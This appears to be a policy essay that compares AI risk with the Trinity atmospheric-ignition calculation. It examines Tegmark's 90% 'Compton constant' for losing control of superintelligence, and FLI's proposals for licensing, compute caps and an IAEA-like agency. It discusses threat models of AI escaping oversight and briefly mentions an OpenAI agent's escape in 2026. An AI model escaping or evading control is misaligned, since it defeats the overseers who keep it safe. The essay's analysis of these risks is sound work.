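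A nuclear reaction in the air would spread only if each newly heated region produced energy faster than it lost it. At the temperatures involved, nuclei share their energy with the surrounding electrons, and fast electrons emit radiation when they pass close to nuclei. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it, so it does little to keep the reaction hot, and the air loses energy faster than the reaction produces it.

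Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set this out in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the test, though physicists had probably used similar arguments during the war. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as their size allows, which is far more often than anyone expected. Even so, they found that "the energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then planned could heat the air that much. They still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and few experiments supported it.

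Physicists at another American weapons laboratory returned to the problem in 1979 and ruled out a spreading nuclear fire in the atmosphere or the oceans. They found that igniting an ocean would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water actually contains.

### Compton's odds

Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, discussed the fear with the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 for the magazine *American Weekly*. He told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Buck also gave odds, but later writers disagree about what they were.

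Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, recounts that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. But in the passage others usually quote from Buck's article, Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of destroying the earth had come out above about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. If that is what Buck wrote, three in a million was the most risk Compton would accept, and "one in three million" is probably a later mix-up.

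The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem during the war, rejected the story. He said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and, as Horgan reports in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that there was "no chance whatever" of an atomic explosion causing such a catastrophe. Bethe's version fits better with the 1946 report, in which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of energy lost to energy gained. Converting that ratio into a probability would require guessing how likely the physics is to be wrong.

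Compton's remark about the Nazis may be more useful to Tegmark than the odds. People who want to build AI quickly often argue that a rival will otherwise get there first. Compton faced about the worst rival imaginable and said that even losing to it would be better than a real chance of killing everyone. But he never had to act on this. According to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer pressed ahead because they feared a German bomb. The Americans tested theirs in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

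### Tegmark's 90%

In May 2025 Tegmark called on companies building superintelligence to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability that people will lose control of it, which he put at 90%. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He thought that if several companies calculated the figure by an agreed method, the result would create political pressure for safety measures.

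A 90% chance is 300,000 times three in a million, and 2.7 million times one in three million. The name "Compton constant" comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, an MIT paper that Tegmark co-wrote on how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They call the Compton story apocryphal and give another figure, three in 100,000, which would make 90% only 30,000 times as large. The multiple doesn't matter much, because anyone who believed the 90% figure would refuse to go ahead whichever version of Compton's odds is right.

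The 90% is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Someone who accepted it and saw an even chance of superintelligence being built in the next 20 years would put the risk over that period at 45%. A ban that held would bring the risk close to zero without changing the 90%. The figure is presumably also conditional on companies continuing roughly as they are now, because Tegmark wants safety standards that would make them show how they plan to keep their models under control, and he must expect these to help. It is also a probability of losing control, which might not kill everyone, whereas igniting the atmosphere would have.

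PC Gamer describes Tegmark's 90% figure as the result of calculations like Compton's, but Engels and colleagues do not give that figure in their main text. They say only that methods like theirs, tried in more realistic settings, could one day provide an estimate, and they stress how widely experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, yet Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome and LeCun considers the probability negligible. Amodei has said 10% to 20%. Tegmark's 90% is best read as another such judgement, from someone who has long thought about the question.

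Engels and colleagues also point out that a low Compton constant might not be enough. Suppose that each new system has a probability *p* of escaping control for good, independently of the others. The chance that people are still in control after *n* systems is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, that chance drops below half with the seventh system, and if *p* is 1%, with the sixty-ninth. AI may be worse than the bomb in this respect. The nitrogen in the air was the same at every nuclear test, so once one explosion had failed to ignite it, similar explosions would not ignite it either. A company that has kept control of one AI system learns less about the next, because the next one is more capable.

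### Sudden or gradual harm

A Compton constant makes sense only if there is some event after which people have lost control. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack doubt that AI will do its damage that way. In *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), they object to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear war. They suggest comparing it with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail far from the fighting. They argue that disinformation, polarisation and mass-produced fake media are already setting off such chains of disruption. They add that all-or-nothing thinking was behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race.

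If they are right, Tegmark's argument about mistakes loses some of its force, because people can notice gradual harm and correct it. But their own example is less comforting than it sounds, because a nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions, and nobody could stop it once the smoke was in the sky. The two pictures can also overlap. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Pillay that the risk grows as people hand more control to increasingly autonomous AI agents. People could lose control that way gradually, over several years. The probability would still be worth estimating, but nobody could wait for a decisive test, as Compton did, before deciding whether to go ahead.

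### Missing theory as a reason for caution

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski made a damaging comparison between the atomic bomb and AI years before Tegmark named his constant. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk against the fear of runaway AI, he said that the Los Alamos physicists could trust their answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. He then went through the premises behind the fear of superintelligence, including that minds much cleverer than ours are possible and that a clever machine would keep improving itself. Nobody can calculate a margin of safety from these premises.

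Other sceptics go further: Gardels reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and colleagues from a Quebec AI institute think extinction from a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". They argue that such an AI would run into many physical limits, that researchers would have chances to step in, and that AI depends on people and would have reason to preserve them. The last point is true today, but it becomes less reassuring as machines take over building and running other machines.

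Cegłowski's point also works against the sceptics, because if no theory can produce Tegmark's 90%, none can produce LeCun's negligible probability either. Defenders of the comparison can reply that the lack of a theory is itself a reason to be careful, and *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a good example from the history of the bomb. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion of six megatons and got 15, because they had thought that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would be inert. Fallout reached more than a thousand people and killed some of them. The designers were outstanding scientists working with well-understood laws. Less than a decade earlier, others had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about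 lithium instead.

Nielsen's worry differs slightly from Tegmark's. He mainly fears that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of cheap ways to destroy civilisation, and he treats loss of control as a special case of that. Castle Bravo supports both worries equally. It shows that experts can miss something deadly even in a field they know well, so people who understand their technology less should leave a wider margin for error. It doesn't support a 90% estimate of the risk, or any other number. Ignorance is a reason to doubt confident high estimates as well as confident low ones, and even a 5% risk is ample reason for caution.

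The physicists' method may be more useful to AI than their odds. Wherever they were ignorant, they assumed the worst and checked whether the answer was still safe. Some AI researchers do something similar when they assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards and test whether the safeguards hold. The physicists could put an upper limit on how readily nitrogen would react, because a nucleus is only so big, but nobody has found a comparable limit on how cleverly a superintelligent machine could get around the people guarding it. A worst-case assumption about superintelligence may therefore not rule anything out.

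The physicists who assessed the risk of catastrophe and cleared the bomb were themselves working on it, and there is little sign that they ever raised the question with the government's civilian leaders. In March 1946, before an underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Tegmark's proposal has a similar flaw, because companies would estimate the danger of their own products. He hopes that agreement among several companies would make the estimate credible, but competitors who all want to go ahead could easily agree on one that is too low.

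## Treaties, licensing and an international agency

Before Tegmark asked companies to estimate the danger of their own products, he proposed leaving the decision to a regulator. In October 2023, he told a US Senate forum that AI falls into three categories (Tegmark, 2023, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*). Narrow systems do one kind of task. Controllable general-purpose systems do many, roughly as well as the brightest people and sometimes better. Uncontrollable systems, which he equated with superintelligence, surpass people by so much that, by definition, nobody can control them.

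He wanted companies to need a licence to release highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow ones meant for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would first examine each system, and the developer would have to prove it was suitable. Nobody would get a licence even to develop an uncontrollable system until there were safeguards guaranteed to control it. His models were the Federal Aviation Administration and the FDA, which he credited with making flying and medicines safe while their industries flourished.

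This plan goes further than the FDA comparison he gave TIME that year, because auditors would also check a company's safety and security arrangements before training began. Such a check might have caught whatever let OpenAI's agent escape in 2026. The main difficulty is predicting which category a planned system will fall into. A drug company can begin with small doses in a few volunteers, but nobody can yet predict from a training plan how controllable the finished model will be. Since the developer carries the burden of proof, the regulator would have to refuse. The licence would therefore work as a ban on the most powerful systems, which Tegmark would accept, whereas the FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year.

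### Three Mile Island

Tegmark also told the senators that regulation protects an industry from its own accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. He said that better oversight could probably have prevented the accident, and that it led to "a near-complete shuttering of the American nuclear energy industry", with no new plants authorised for over 30 years.

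He was right about the 30 years, since regulators approved no new plant until 2012, but wrong about the shuttering. Utilities finished more than 40 reactors that they were already building, and American nuclear plants produced over twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979. The accident was also not the main reason that orders fell. They had already dropped from about 40 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978, because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected, interest rates were high, and construction had run far over budget. The accident made matters worse, because regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes. It hurt an industry that was already in trouble, so it is weak evidence that one bad accident would stall AI, which has plenty of customers and investors.

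The reactor also had a licence from a specialised US nuclear regulator. Tegmark's better point concerns Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at another of its reactors, in Ohio, and the operators had misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the company warned colleagues that this could happen again, but the company did not alert its customers. Tegmark's plan includes a duty to report such near misses, which might have done more good than a stricter inspection before the plant opened.

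### What FLI has asked for internationally

FLI's first proposals for an international body were modest. The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), sent to the UN in the month of the pause letter, called for an advisory body open to every country and an expert panel like the one on climate change. If that worked, "future efforts" could design an agency that "emulates the mission" of the IAEA. FLI did not say what powers the agency would have. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) proposed national AI agencies that would "eventually" coordinate within a dedicated international body, again with no stated powers. Its detailed proposals were all for national regulation. Governments would make companies assess the risks before getting large amounts of computing power, and chips would alert regulators to unauthorised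 training runs.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a bolder proposal before Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Its *Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) include a draft declaration in which governments would commission a blueprint for a new global agency. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards such as limits on dangerous capabilities, and help governments enforce those standards. Under the draft, the agency would "ensure global adherence", but FLI did not mention inspectors or penalties, and it left the licensing of large training runs to national governments.

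In February 2024 FLI published the *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* with The Elders, a group of former political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. The signatories asked governments to relaunch nuclear arms control talks, conclude a pandemic treaty and "start to build the global governance needed" for AI. The AI request was by far the vaguest of the three. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

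*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) was far more specific. An example plan in its appendixes begins with the US government asking companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). The United States would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. It would also make companies register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Then the United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency "analogous to the International Atomic Energy Agency".

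This agency would receive reports of computation directly from the hardware. It would agree on limits on computation with the member states, and the states would give those limits the force of law. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if someone found a way to guarantee safety. Members would get technical help, and other countries would lose access to the best chips.

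The offer of help resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the proposed agency's powers go well beyond those of the IAEA. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot tell a country how much uranium to enrich. It also leaves alone the weapons of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because each side limited its own arsenal and inspected the other's.

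Aguirre, now FLI's chief executive, has asked for an equivalent of the IAEA, but FLI's own submissions only raised the idea as a possibility. Its recent submissions are milder still. FLI's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), written for a meeting in India, asks countries to build the capacity to audit AI within their borders. Its *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) does not request a treaty. FLI may simply have tailored its requests to the occasion.

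The Future of Life Institute has proposed the fewest mechanisms for carrying out its boldest demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 calls for this prohibition and says governments should not lift it until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatories by the count on the institute's page.

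The second condition partly answers critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference, who objected that scientists had settled a public question among themselves. The first condition will be hard to meet. Biologists relaxed their rules after years of contained experiments, but under a prohibition nobody could experiment on superintelligence itself. The evidence would have to come from weaker systems, and researchers would have to agree on how far it applies to stronger ones. That could take a very long time, given how much Hinton and LeCun disagree.

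### The "suicide race"

People who want faster AI development also cite nuclear history. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Tegmark (2024) replied, "An AGI race is a suicide race".

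In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark called the race to AGI a suicide race, which both sides lose if either one finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His reason was that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He told Euronews (2024) that if humanity goes extinct, "who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American". He argued that each country should therefore adopt safety standards for its own sake, as it did for drugs and aircraft, and that the United States and China would then have reason to harmonise their rules and press everyone else to follow. The essay proposes no powers for an international agency, but Tegmark expected coordination along the lines of *A Narrow Path*, another group's plan to put the most advanced AI development under a single international body.

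A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the odds. Suppose that a country which builds superintelligence gains *W* if it keeps control, that everyone loses *C* if it does not, and that the probability of losing control is *p*. If its rival is holding back, the country does better by building only if

(1 − *p*)*W* > *pC*

If the probability of catastrophe is 90%, as Tegmark estimates, building makes sense only if victory is more than nine times as good as the catastrophe is bad. At 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, building makes sense unless the catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as victory is good. Human extinction surely is that bad, so the argument holds even at a much lower estimate than Tegmark's, but a leader who thinks the probability is negligible will still want to build.

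The calculation changes if the rival is building anyway, because a country that holds back may still suffer the catastrophe, or lose to the rival if the rival keeps control. Restraint is in each country's interest only while it expects the other to hold back too. This is more hopeful than the trap Tallinn described, in which cheating is advantageous even when everyone else cooperates. But self-interest alone is not enough, and each side needs some way to check on the other. Tegmark can fairly add that racing pushes the rival to cut corners and so raises *p*.

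Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* counters that countries racing for AGI see the loss of sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so fear of destruction will not stop them the way it stopped nuclear war. Compton's remark about the Nazis ranked destruction as worse, but he made it 14 years after the war, and no government has said anything similar about AI. Rather than continuing the race, the essay calls for changing the game so that restraint does not depend on trust.

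### Uranium and chips

Aguirre's proposed agency depends on a comparison between computing power and nuclear material. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he describes large amounts of computing power as scarce, expensive and hard to produce, "like enriched uranium". One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. According to the Future of Life Institute, five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power.

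Chips may even be easier to control than uranium, because they can transmit information about themselves. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a query within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of whoever sent it. A manufacturer could also build chips that stop after a set amount of computation and need new authorization to continue.

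The comparison is weaker on quantities. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure depends on physics. Nobody knows how much computation makes an AI system dangerous, and the amount falls as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If large AI models improved at that rate, after three years a training run at his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what had once taken about 16 times as much computation. The agency would have to cut the cap to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to keep the same limit on capability.

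Aguirre chose his cap of 10²⁷ in March 2025 because it was more than any existing model had used. Training computation grows about fivefold a year, according to FLI's fact sheet, so the largest models have probably passed the cap. Imposing it now would mean withdrawing systems that people already use, which Aguirre thinks is exceedingly difficult.

Counting weapons, as nuclear treaties do, does not carry over to AI. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to check. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original. An AI treaty therefore has to control the training of models or the chips that run them. Aguirre would do both, including a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on running AI. He would also count the computation used to make a large model towards the total for any smaller model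 trained on its output. This rule closes a loophole in principle, but an inspector cannot tell from a file of weights how the model was made.

Private ownership of most advanced AI is less of an obstacle to international oversight than it looks. Although governments own nuclear weapons, the IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors under agreements with governments. A government may also find it easier to restrict a company than its own army. Problems are likely to arise earlier, when the companies lobby against the rules. Aguirre complains that they say they favour reasonable regulation but oppose nearly every specific proposal.

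The most serious difference between nuclear technology and AI is that AI is general-purpose. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, so inspectors can learn a lot about the intended use from the material. But the same chips can train a medical model and a hacking tool, and one model may serve both purposes. Most countries gave up little when they renounced the bomb, whereas a low limit on AI could require them to give up a lot.

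Tegmark's answer to senators in 2023 was that the existing generation of AI could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of. That claim looks much weaker now. According to FLI's fact sheet, AI agents succeed half the time at software and similar tasks that would take a human programmer almost 17 hours, up from about ten minutes two years earlier. A lasting freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have prevented that gain. The freeze might still have been worth it, but it would have meant giving up more than he told the senators.

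### Monitoring large computing sites

Defenders of a treaty can reply to much of this that inspectors would need to examine only the few sites able to train the most powerful models. By Aguirre's figures, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep about 100,000 of the chips common in early 2025 busy for roughly four months. They would draw more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on this. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and track AI chips because the two countries do not trust each other.

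Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes how countries could check this by installing special-purpose hardware in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, verified by all sides, that could run tests on secret material without revealing it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount, location and use of computing power among what outsiders could check now or soon.

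The Oxford researchers are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political resistance. This is awkward for FLI, whose oldest treaty campaign concerns those weapons. Algorithms are the other weak point, because monitoring large sites will miss a dangerous model if one ever needs only a modest number of chips.

Detection also has to lead to action. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium in 1992, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Governments would have less time to respond with AI, since a finished model can spread in minutes, and they might not agree that a violation mattered. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the worst danger lies in the race itself or in an ambiguous period before AGI,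 when nobody would be sure how close a rival was. Aguirre concedes that the record of stopping major powers from building something they badly want "isn't great". His plan requires Washington and Beijing each to decide against superintelligence first, and monitoring could not bring about that decision. It could then reassure each government that the other was keeping its word, as the suicide-race argument requires.

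### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments discussed AI extensively in 2026 but made few binding commitments. In June, a UN scientific panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists unequal access to AI, human rights and international cooperation among the recurring themes. More important for a treaty, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the two countries are moving further apart.

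Also in July, more than 1,100 scientists and AI company staff signed a call to "deliberately pace" AI development. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Any version of Aguirre's plan would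 first need the agreement of the US and Chinese governments.

The campaign on autonomous weapons got further and then stalled. Before September's forum in New York, which FLI sponsored with six governments and others, more than 70 states had said they were willing to start treaty negotiations, according to FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported binding rules by midway through November's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block everyone else. Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the talks ended without binding rules.

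In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged the frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s after talks under the same convention disappointed them, and they won a treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the use of landmines still fell sharply for many years. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia announced they were leaving the treaty because they thought they might need the mines.
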